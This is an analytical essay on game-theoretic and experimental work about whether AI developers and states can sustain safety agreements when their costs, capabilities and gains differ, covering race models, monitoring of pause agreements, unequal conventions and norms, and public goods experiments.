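Developers may fail to notice a breach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition for any number of players with different payoffs and chances of being caught. Let *G* be what a player gains this year from a breach, *v* what it gains each year from general compliance over general defection, and ψ the chance that others detect its breach. The threat to end cooperation works only if (1 − δ)*G* is no greater than δψ*v* for every player separately. In the example, *G* is 1 for A and 3 for B, while *v* is 3 for A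 and 1 for B.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Discount factor A needs | Discount factor B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Inspectors with limited time should therefore watch B more closely, although B may see this as a further burden. A's payment also becomes less effective, because B still collects it when a breach goes unnoticed. With a 50% chance of detection, the payment lowers the discount factor B needs from 0.86 to 0.71 and raises the one A needs from 0.40 to 0.60.

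Dasdan proved that, under these conditions, no other arrangement based on public information sustains permanent compliance better, unless the others can punish a cheater more harshly than by abandoning the rule. A government fine would be one such punishment. The result also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, and a false report ended the agreement, A and B would have less future cooperation to lose. B would then need a discount factor of 0.79, even if inspectors detected every real breach.

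The risk that a new developer will enter outside the rule has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a newcomer makes the agreement worthless. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 then behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is still high enough for A to comply but no longer high enough for B, so the rule can break years before anyone enters.

Adding developers to the rule can make it easier or harder to enforce. If a new member's tests are also worth 4 to every member, a cheater has more to lose, and with three members a developer like B needs a discount factor of only 3/8. But if each developer's tests are worth a fixed total of 8, shared equally, each of four members gets only 2 from them. A developer like B then needs a discount factor of 5/6, and one like A needs 1/2.

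These figures assume that everyone stops complying after a single breach, which is hard to believe in a larger group. Suppose three developers have yearly testing costs of 5, 5 and 7, and each one's tests are worth 4 a year to every developer. If the developer with a cost of 7 leaves, the other two still get 3 each by carrying on, so they have little reason to stop. The one that left gets 8 without testing, compared with 5 if it complies. With only two developers, the threat to stop is more believable, because a developer that kept testing alone would lose money.

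A developer that expects to win the race soon may not fear later retaliation. Askell and colleagues noted that a sudden leap in AI capabilities would make responsible development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a breach would give A a 25% chance of an unbeatable lead worth 40. This raises the value of a breach by 10, to 14. A now needs a discount factor of 0.79, which is more than B needs, so A has become more likely to break the rule even though its testing costs are lower.

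### Early models of AI races

The repeated game leaves out technical progress, which changes what developers can gain from cheating. In an early formal model of an AI race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Askell and colleagues report that the leading teams in this model take more risks when they have a close competitor. They add that greater enmity between teams should also make cooperation harder, because losing is then worse.

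In the 2016 model, knowing more about a rival's progress can also make a disaster more likely. Each team chooses only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can cut corners on safety but can't reward the rival for holding back. In the repeated game, information helps because developers can use it to punish cheating.

Askell and colleagues' 2019 analysis allows payoffs to differ between companies. They pointed out that cooperation may create more total value yet leave one company no better off. In that case, cooperation becomes more likely if the companies can redistribute the gains. They did not calculate how much redistribution would be enough.

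Some later models treat the competitors as identical. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race with a hidden number of rounds. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and carries a fee, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a prize, but may suffer a setback that becomes more likely with each unsafe step it took. Unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, and only the risk to the eventual winner counts against it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical players and leaves unequal investment in safety to companion work.

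### When would two firms slow down without a government?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can at any moment set its speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparation, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

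A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2. Profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race, and at half that rate if both keep pace with the threshold. Racing together adds 1/2 to the growth rate, which is worthwhile only if the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is below 1/2.

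A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses 1 from its own growth rate while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. In general, the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) for slowing down together and (1 − *g*)α for slowing down alone. If the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

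| Hazard in the example | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race; permanent pacing is impossible |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

These results assume that the firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race. In the middle range, the firms have a coordination problem without a conflict. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit to each firm and racing together about 0.34, so both prefer pacing together. But each will race if it expects the other to race. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

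A self-enforcing agreement is not always the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh also found cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing along it. Taking turns carries risk in their model, whereas pacing carries none.

### What happens when one firm leads

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader can race forever, slow down immediately, or race a little further and then wait.

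Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, the follower is at 0.10, and the hazard is again 0.9. The leader slows to half speed while the follower races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Both then pace. At first only the leader slows down, and it loses its whole lead, but it prefers this to racing because slowing down avoids the danger.

The leader accepts this only because it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. If the follower were going to keep racing, the leader would race throughout, because that would be worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit, slightly more than the 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower caught up and then racing. The follower also has a reason to catch up quickly, because a longer wait would make slowing down less attractive to the leader.

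If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger in the meantime. High risk does not guarantee an immediate pause either. In another example, where the hazard is just above the upper cutoff, a leader that has already passed the threshold races further before it stops and lets its rival catch up.

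This pattern resembles a limit on capability that stops the most advanced developer first, not a uniform waiting period, which would slow both firms and tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh did not study a pacing strategy in which both firms slow equally while one stays ahead, so we can't infer from their results whether a follower would keep to such a rule.

### Unequal profits and hidden progress

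For one result, Fudenberg and Koh allowed the two firms to have different profit functions. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and each threatens to race forever if the other stops pacing. As long as the hazard is never high enough to make slowing down alone worthwhile, the firms can pace permanently if and only if each does at least as well when both pace as when both race, at the start and at every later stage.

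Suppose the second firm in the example loses only half as much from its rival's progress, so its β is 0.5. Because it suffers less in a race, it would prefer joint pacing only if the hazard were at least 0.75, while the first firm still needs only 0.5. If the hazard is 0.6, the first firm wants to pace and the second does not, so they race. Restraint now costs the firms profit instead of spending on tests, but the firm with the most to lose from restraint still decides the outcome.

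Fudenberg and Koh also studied identical firms that can hide new capabilities until they release them. A firm that secretly races during the lag before release keeps its lead even if its rival then starts racing too. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, their formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

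This is a technical reason for Amodei's embedded evaluators, whether or not they suit Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they could shorten or remove the lag, which would make secret racing less attractive. But they would not help if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, because the firms would then prefer to race even with perfect information.

### Leaders and followers in an international race

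States can differ too, and a pause that suits the leader may not suit the follower. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Each state pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, but their thresholds differ because their capabilities do.

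Both states pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough for both, and both race if it would be bad enough for neither. Mutual racing arises most easily when the two are nearly level. In between, both pausing and both racing may be equilibria, so each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Or the leader may pause while the follower races for a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that catches up can still be worse off if the race continues, so it may stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the states choose only once, and the follower's chance of winning can outweigh its fear of a catastrophe.

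*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause frontier AI. The two must pay for enough monitoring to deter secret development. The agreement can hold only if that monitoring costs no more than the smaller of the two countries' gains from cooperating.

This limit becomes harder to meet as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power, so 24 months into the pause the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. The leader has less time to respond to cheating, and the countries need more monitoring to deter it. They can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain the agreement at all.

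Inequality does not always make agreements harder to enforce. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A capability gap can therefore give the leader time to respond, but unequal gains make it harder to keep both countries in the agreement. Because the scenario is illustrative, its comparisons between cases are more useful than its dates.

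Gan also shows how outsiders can undermine a domestic rule. If the follower keeps racing, both a monthly limit on risk and a required delay before using new models for research reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe. But they raise the global chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when AI is already highly capable.

### When one company builds on another's model

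In two further models, companies work on the same AI product at different stages. In both, a regulator enforces the rule, but the companies can still shift the cost of complying.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each invests in the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either or both.

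In their simplest example, the two companies have identical costs and split the revenue equally. Solving it for three cases gives these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 from the specialist's finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
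| 0.5 from the developer's model and 1 from the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without the requirement of 0.4, the companies would have reached a higher safety level, but imposing it makes the product less safe. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then pays for all of the safety, and the developer's profit rises.

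Requirements on both companies can make both better off. Without requirements, each invests too little because the other takes half the revenue from its investment. A binding rule assures each that the other will do its share. Laufer and colleagues proved that weak rules can backfire and well-placed ones can benefit both companies across a range of cases where their costs differ. They did not study competing developers.

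Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, added competition among the companies that use the AI model. One provider sells access to several rival firms, which bear the costs of the AI model's mistakes. Minimum safety requirements do not backfire in this setting. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues treating costs more simply, leaving out downstream competition, and not modeling bargaining directly. Weak rules therefore do not always backfire, so the possibility has to be checked for each market.

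In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, and it happens because a safer model lowers a firm's costs and helps it win business from rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little. Its safety work benefits every customer, but because it negotiates a separate fee with each one, it receives only part of the gain, even though the customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety.

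Tsoy also shows that the company legally responsible for a cost may not be the one that bears it. If a regulator shifts part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and everyone's profits and safety investments stay the same. A rule that appears to burden a large developer may therefore cost its customers more than it costs the developer.

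Tsoy's main results assume that the competing firms have the same costs. In an extension with different costs, the provider's investment behaves similarly, though the formulas are harder to interpret. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it applies better to chatbots that give bad advice than to an agreement to pace frontier AI development.

### Which results allow for unequal costs?

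The models differ in what they allow to be unequal, and few cover the case that matters most for a shared safety standard.

| Model | Inequality it allows | Effect of the inequality | Important case left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasdan | Payoffs and chances of detection | Every player must meet the condition separately | False alarms and outside penalties |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Starting capabilities; profits in one result | A leader may let its rival catch up; each firm must prefer pacing to racing | More than two firms; unequal profits with hidden progress |
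| Roussel and colleagues | Capabilities | One state may pause while the other races | Repeated choices |
| Gan | Capabilities and gains | The smaller gain limits how much monitoring is worth paying for | More than two countries |
| Laufer and colleagues | Costs at two stages of production | Weak rules can still backfire, and rules on both companies can still help both | Competing developers |
| Tsoy | Costs of competing customers, in an extension | The provider's investment behaves similarly | Catastrophic risk |

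In more realistic models, an agreement will likely still have to satisfy each party separately, because any party can break it. Exact cutoffs, such as a hazard of 0.5 or a pause of 18.9 months, are much less likely to stay the same. None of these models combines several frontier developers, different compliance costs, hidden progress and payments between developers. A payment that brings both A and B to a discount factor of 1/2 works in the simple repeated game, but nobody has shown that a similar payment would sustain a pacing agreement in which one developer is ahead and others could enter.

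## How do unequal conventions and norms arise, and why do they last?

Developer B may have good reason to keep following a rule that favours developer A, but this does not explain how the rule arose. A may have had the power to insist on it, or the two may have come to follow it by accident. Once the rule is in place, even developers it disadvantages may come to see following it as a duty.

### What counts as a convention

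The philosopher David Lewis published an influential definition of a convention in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
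4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would want all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Driving on the right is a clear example of a convention. It is arbitrary, as the fifth condition requires, because driving on the left would have worked as well.

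Suppose A and B have settled on standard X, which gives A 4 and B 2, although B wanted Y. The standard easily meets four of the conditions. B would rather use X than be the only one not using it, and A would feel the same about Y. The third is doubtful, because A and B rank the two standards differently, and "approximately" is too vague to show how much disagreement the definition allows.

The yearly testing rule more clearly fails to meet Lewis's definition, because B gains that year by skipping its tests while A complies, so B does not prefer that everyone conform. The economist Robert Sugden and several philosophers think the definition is too narrow for reasons like this. Sugden's example is two academics who regularly swap houses. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but looking after it could still become a convention between them.

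### Following a norm without agreeing with it

Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms. Once X is in use, A expects B to keep using it and would lose 4 if B stopped, so A would probably blame B for stopping. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, because people could follow a convention without thinking that anyone ought to.

According to Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to their situation and prefer to follow it when they believe two things. They must believe that enough others follow the rule, and that enough others think they should follow it too. For some people, the second belief is enough only if they also think the others might punish them for breaking the rule.

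Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations where people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Standard X is therefore a convention and not a social norm, since B would use it even if A had no opinion about what B ought to do. The testing rule can be a social norm even if B doesn't think the tests are worthwhile, as long as B believes that A runs them and thinks B should too.

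A norm can change how B ranks outcomes, so that cheating alone is no longer its favourite. If B follows a norm of cooperation, it likes joint compliance best, then joint defection, then cheating alone, and being cheated least. B will then test whenever it expects A to test, even without a threat of retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.6, B was too impatient to keep the testing rule out of self-interest, but it could still keep the rule as a norm. If B stops expecting A to comply, it goes back to pursuing its own interest.

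People can also keep following a norm that most of them dislike. Bicchieri describes women who would prefer not to wear a veil, but who each assume the others wear theirs out of deep religious conviction. Each thinks she is the exception, so none questions the practice. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Safety staff at several AI developers might likewise keep running a test that they all privately think is useless, because each team believes the others take it seriously. An anonymous survey might be enough to end the practice.

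Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may survive longer than others because nobody sees who breaks them, but may collapse quickly once people learn how common violations are. Any safety norm that covers work done inside a company risks the same collapse. Developers that comply only for fear of punishment will skip the tests nobody can check, and one leak could then end other developers' belief that the norm is widely followed.

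### Norms that protect an unequal arrangement

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit explained norms by the problems they solve. Sunstein's *Where Do Norms Come From?* describes the three kinds she distinguished. A prisoner's dilemma norm, such as "run your tests even when nobody is looking", stops people from making choices that would leave them all worse off. A coordination norm, such as "report accidents in this format", helps people who want to act alike settle on one way of doing so. A norm of partiality preserves an unequal arrangement for the party it favours.

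The favoured party may need such a norm even when the arrangement is an equilibrium. If B abandoned X, A would lose more than B, so B might leave out of anger or threaten to leave to get better terms. A could respond by giving B part of its gains, hiding how well it was doing, or persuading B that B was better off than before. Piper (1988) reports in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms* that Ullmann-Margalit thought a norm would work best. B would then see leaving as wrong as well as costly. She thought such norms look impersonal and so hide what she called "an exercise of power".

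A uniform safety standard looks impersonal too, because its wording is the same for everyone. What people condemn can show which kind of norm it supports. If they blame any developer that releases a model without serious precautions, the norm helps solve a prisoner's dilemma. If they also blame B for choosing a pause that protects the public just as well as A's tests do, that extra blame mainly protects A. The same slogan about responsible development could encourage both kinds of blame.

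Sunstein finds the idea important but short of examples. Ullmann-Margalit's main cases were private property and inheritance, which depend heavily on law, and private property can also be seen as a solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein also suspects that norms of partiality are harder to maintain than the other two kinds unless the disadvantaged believe they benefit. Piper objects that Ullmann-Margalit never explains where these norms come from. Ullmann-Margalit denied that the advantaged consciously create them, but offered no other account.

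### Power or accident

Knight argues in *Institutions and Social Conflict* that social rules are mostly a by-product of conflicts over who gets what. People bargain for the best terms for themselves, and those who can best withstand a failure to agree tend to get them. Others see the pattern, come to expect it and adjust their behavior, and it becomes a general rule even though nobody set out to serve the group.

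This could happen in the choice between X and Y. Suppose A gets 1 if the developers fail to match, while B gets nothing. A then does better by insisting on X if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to give way, while B's threshold for insisting on Y is 33%. If each thinks the other is 30% likely to give way, A insists, B yields and they adopt X. If the same thing happens in later disputes, B will start to expect A to insist, and A will need its outside option less and less.

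B still does better under X than with no shared standard, but other parties may not. Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that politics often produces institutions that are good for some people and bad for others, because some have the power to impose their will. If A and B persuaded a government to require X of everyone, a third developer that had been content with its own tests could end up worse off.

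In Sugden's account, an unequal convention can arise even among people with equal power. Suppose two people want the same object, which is worth 2. If both are willing to share, each gets 1. If only one insists on having it all, that person gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both insist, they fight and each loses 1. Now suppose that, by chance, a few people begin to give way to whoever already has the object. Anyone who notices does best to insist when they have it and give way when they don't, so the practice spreads. Once most people follow it, a newcomer who ignores it does worse. The resulting convention favours possessors, though nobody designed it.

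A similar convention among developers might be that whoever publishes a standard first gets to keep it. This would favour A if it happened to publish first, even if B was richer and could more easily do without an agreement.

The two accounts differ most clearly about what happens when power shifts. If B became as strong as A, Knight would expect B to press for new terms, whereas a convention of Sugden's kind could continue for as long as everyone expected it to. The INTELSAT members that acquired their own satellites did reopen the terms, which fits Knight better. *'Whatever Is, Is Right'?*, a 2006 lecture on the economic institutions of pre-industrial Europe, concludes that conflict over distribution explains these institutions better than efficiency does. That counts against the view that institutions survive because they are efficient, but Sugden's conventions don't have to be efficient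 either.

Frontier developers are few and bargain openly, so Knight's account is probably the better guide to how they would choose their first standard. Sugden's account may help explain why they would keep that standard after the balance of power changed.

### One round of a bargaining game

Evolutionary models show step by step how expectations like these can form. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates players who meet in pairs to divide something worth 100. Each player demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

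Players remember what their most recent opponents demanded and assume the next opponent will behave similarly. Suppose a start-up and a large developer are dividing the savings from a shared testing laboratory, and each remembers ten past opponents of the other type.

| | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Past opponents who demanded 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Past opponents who demanded 50 | 3 | 1 |
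| Past opponents who demanded 70 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected payoff from demanding 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected payoff from demanding 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Expected payoff from demanding 70 | 14 | 56 |

A demand of 30 always succeeds, because no opponent can ask for more than 70. The start-up expects a demand of 50 to succeed half the time, which would yield only 25 on average, so it demands 30. The large developer demands 70, and both get what they asked for.

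Each player then replaces its oldest memory with one of this round. The start-up remembers another opponent who demanded 70, and the large developer remembers another who settled for 30. Both now have at least as much reason to make the same demand next time. The start-up would prefer an equal split, but it can't get one by changing its own demand while large developers keep asking for 70.

### Why the very long run favours equal shares

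The simulation builds on Peyton Young's 1993 model of bargaining between two groups. Each player looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best against that sample, but occasionally makes a mistake. If nobody made mistakes, two groups that had settled on 70 and 30 would keep those shares forever. Because players do make them, every convention eventually breaks down, though some are harder to dislodge than others.

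Suppose the convention is that large developers get 70 and start-ups get 30. If a few start-ups mistakenly demand 50, some large developers who demanded 70 will get nothing. A large developer that sees a share *p* of start-ups demanding 50 expects 70(1 − *p*) if it demands 70, and is guaranteed 50 if it demands 50. It lowers its demand to 50 once *p* exceeds 2/7 (about 29%).

Now suppose both groups demand 50. If a share *p* of large developers mistakenly demand 70, a start-up expects 50(1 − *p*) from demanding 50 and a guaranteed 30 from demanding 30. It switches to 30 only when *p* reaches 40%. Other mistakes could also overturn either convention, but they would have to be more common.

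With samples of ten, three mistakes are enough to disturb the unequal convention, while disturbing the equal one takes four. If each mistake has a 1% chance, four particular mistakes are a hundred times less likely than three. This ratio grows as mistakes become rarer, so over a long enough period the groups spend nearly all their time at equal shares.

Young found that when players can choose from many possible divisions, they tend in the long run to settle on one close to Nash's bargaining solution. The group whose members look at more of the past tends to get a larger share, because a few odd demands are less likely to sway them. A developer with enough staff to study every earlier negotiation might have this advantage over one that remembered only the last few.

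Predictions about the very long run also depend on how people depart from a convention. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several possibilities in a related model. If people depart only on purpose, to seek better terms, and do so less often when they would lose more by it, the model predicts equal gains for both sides. If they depart only on purpose but the size of the loss makes no difference, it predicts Nash's solution. If they depart by accident, it predicts other divisions.

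### How labels lead to lasting inequality

Axtell and colleagues first simulated players who all looked alike. The only settled norm in this version is for everyone to demand 50 percent of the pie, but some groups never reached it. In one run, the players demanded only 30 or 70 percent, so their combined demands were often too high or too low. They averaged about a quarter of the pie each, half of what equal sharing would have given them, and this lasted for more than a billion periods. Nobody had a reason to try demanding 50, because that would succeed only against someone who demanded 30, and a demand of 70 would succeed against the same person and get more.

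The researchers then gave each player a visible label, dark or light. The labels had nothing to do with ability, but players remembered dark and light opponents separately. Each group had 50 players, who remembered 20 encounters and chose at random a fifth of the time. Different random starting points led to very different societies. In one, everyone shared roughly equally. In another, after 225 periods, players shared equally within each group, but dark players demanded 70 from light ones and usually got it. In a third, dark players dominated light ones, who also failed to agree on how to share among themselves.

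O'Connor (2025) explains the effect of labels as symmetry breaking. When two identical strangers meet, they have no basis for deciding which of them should demand the larger share, so an equal split is the only efficient division that everyone can learn to expect. Labels let people follow a rule such as "blues get more and oranges get less", which is unfair but efficient. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Norms* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2018) defines equity as equal rewards for people who contribute equally, and finds that inequitable conventions are much more likely than equitable ones to emerge in simple models.

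A small real difference between players can have the same effect as a meaningless label. Suppose a start-up and a large developer each remember four opponents who demanded 30, one who demanded 50 and five who demanded 70. If failing to agree leaves the start-up with nothing, it expects 30 from demanding 30, 25 from demanding 50 and 28 from demanding 70, so it demands 30. If failing to agree leaves the large developer with 5, it expects 31 from demanding 70, so it demands 70. The large developer's advantage of 5 has led to a gap of 40 between their shares, and later players will remember that result.

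Group size can also matter. In earlier simulations, O'Connor found that a minority tends to get less because its members often meet majority members, who rarely meet them. The minority therefore adapts sooner, often by lowering its demands. But frontier developers are the minority here, with many more start-ups than frontier developers, so this effect alone would tend to favour the start-ups.

Equal sharing may be the hardest convention to dislodge, but that helps little if players take too long to reach it. Ten unlabelled players who remembered 13 encounters and chose at random a tenth of the time took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from constant disputes to equal sharing. Divisions between labelled groups ended so rarely that Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long they lasted. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, gave the players a more elaborate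 way of thinking and also found lasting discrimination, though he thought existing biases were growing stronger rather than classes emerging.

These models describe large groups of people who meet at random and never discuss terms, but a handful of AI developers could quickly write a new agreement if they all wanted to. The models are more relevant to repeated dealings between large developers and many smaller companies, where a habit of giving way might spread without anyone agreeing to it.

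### Three senses of stability

A rule can be stable because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it, because it survives shocks, or because people accept it as fair. These often go together, but they don't have to. Equal testing duties might seem fair to every developer and still collapse because each could gain by cheating. The 70–30 division lasts for a very long time in the simulations even though the labels it is based on are meaningless.

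Standard X can be stable in the first sense without being accepted as fair. Suppose B's directors think it unjust that A gets 4 while B gets 2, and would give up 1 unit to escape it. Staying with X is then worth 1 to them overall and leaving is worth 0, so B stays. Someone who saw only B's compliance might wrongly conclude that the directors were content.

In *Inequality and Indignation*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2002) describe how such feelings, when they become stronger, can lead the disadvantaged side to rebel even though it can only lose materially. In their starkest example, the existing arrangement gives one side 2 and the other 1, and every alternative gives both nothing. The disadvantaged side will still rebel if indignation makes staying feel like −2. In the case of X, B would leave once its sense of injustice exceeded 2 units.

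Resentment can also make a rule more vulnerable to shocks. Suppose customers start to care less about common standards, and the payoff from X falls by 1.5 for each developer, leaving A with 2.5 and B with 0.5. If B thinks the standard is fair, it stays, because 0.5 is still better than the 0 it would get by leaving. If resentment lowers B's payoff by another 1, staying is worth −0.5 and B leaves. Before the shock, an observer would have seen B follow the standard in both cases.

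Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that people may put up with inequality rather than resent it if the inequality is trivial, if it comes from luck or from what they see as a real difference between the parties, if they can take turns, or if both sides gain. B might accept X more readily if it thought A had earned its advantage by hiring testers early than if it thought A had written the rule to suit itself. A's reasons for proposing a standard could therefore affect whether the standard lasts, even if they don't affect whether it works.

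Developers who resent an unequal standard may still follow it, because each would rather another took the risk of leaving first. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe "indignation entrepreneurs", who help people overcome this reluctance by showing them that others are angry too. David Sacks's warning that large AI companies might write safety rules in their own favour could have this effect on smaller ones. A law may convince people that an unequal rule is legitimate, or it may reveal how many of them object to it. However, companies may be slower than individuals to give up money over an injustice, because their directors have to justify the loss to investors.

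## What do experiments show when members of a group face different costs?

Experimenters can measure how much money people will give up to resist a share they think unfair. Many use the public goods game, which resembles the testing rule but lets each player decide how much to contribute. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, put players in groups of three and gave each 20 points to keep or contribute to a shared project. Each point contributed paid every player half a point, for a group total of 1.5. If all three contributed everything, each ended with 30 points. If one player kept everything while the other two contributed everything, that player ended with 40 and the others with 20 each.

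Some groups could also use costly punishment. After each round, the players saw what everyone had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each point a player spent took 3 points from the target. A player who cared only about money would never punish in the last round, because punishment could no longer change anyone's behaviour.

### Which rule do unequal groups enforce?

Reuben and Riedl wanted to know what people treat as a fair contribution when the members of a group differ. They had 210 students in Amsterdam play ten rounds, always with the same two partners. In some groups, one member started with 40 points instead of 20. In others, one member got 0.75 from each point in the project while the rest got 0.5. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. With punishment, they stayed high, as these averages over all ten rounds show:

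| How one member differed | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.2 each | 16.2 each |
| Had 40 points but could contribute only 20 | 9.4 from that member, 6.8 from each of the others | 15.3 from that member, 15.7 from each of the others |
| Had 40 points and could contribute them all | 9.1 and 7.5 | 28.3 and 15.4 |
| Benefited more from the project | 9.9 and 8.6 | 14.6 and 12.2 |

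In about 40% of the groups with punishment, everyone contributed the maximum in at least half the rounds. For the remaining groups, Reuben and Riedl estimated what players thought the others owed from the pattern of punishments. When the richer member could contribute all 40 points, the richer member and the others both punished as if the richer member owed about twice as much. When nobody could contribute more than 20, they punished as if everyone owed the same, even though the richer member earned nearly twice as much.

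The richer member started with 40 points in both cases, so the limit on contributions seems to have changed what the group thought was fair. The way a safety standard measures contributions might similarly affect what developers think is fair. They may compare numbers of evaluators if each must supply ten, but percentages of revenue if each must spend 1% on testing.

The groups with unequal benefits are the closest match to developers with unequal compliance costs. A member who gets 0.75 back from each point gives up only 0.25 by contributing it, while the others give up 0.5. In these groups, each side seems to have enforced the rule that suited it better. Members with the higher benefit punished as if everyone should contribute the same amount, while the others punished as if the member with the higher benefit should contribute twice as much, which would have made everyone's earnings equal.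 But this result comes from only six groups, and it weakens when Reuben and Riedl add the groups that reached full contributions.

Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 other students, who had nothing at stake, what the remaining members should contribute if one had given less than the maximum. When all the members were alike, 74% of the answers called for equal contributions. When benefits were unequal, the answers were more divided: 29% would have equalised earnings, 24% made contributions proportional to benefits and only 16% called for equal contributions. Developers who disagree about whether equal costs or equal tests are fair may therefore both be sincere.

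In other experiments, inequality had mixed effects on contributions. Reuben and Riedl list seven that varied how much money players started with. Contributions fell in three, rose in two and stayed about the same in the other two. Differences in what players gain or produce seem to hinder cooperation more. In an earlier experiment by Reuben and Riedl, players who gained little from the project were reluctant to contribute more after others had punished them. Tan and Noussair found that punishment raised contributions less when some members' contributions were more productive than others'.

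### When punishment starts a feud

People who think a punishment is unjust may retaliate. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, tested whether this happens more often when people can reasonably disagree about which rule is fair. They created such disagreement by giving players different benefits from the project. This made punishment much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud. The possibility of a feud helped sustain cooperation, but the cost of the feuds cancelled out the gains from cooperation.

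In Reuben and Riedl's game, full cooperation earns each of three identical players an extra 10 points a round. If two of them each spend 3 points punishing the other, each loses 12 points, which is more than they gain from a round of full cooperation.

Their players had less opportunity to feud, however, because they learned how many punishment points they had received but not who had sent them. An AI developer would often know who had punished it. If A publicly accused B of neglecting its tests, or shut B out of a joint project, B could do the same to A. B would have more reason to retaliate if it believed it had already contributed its fair share.

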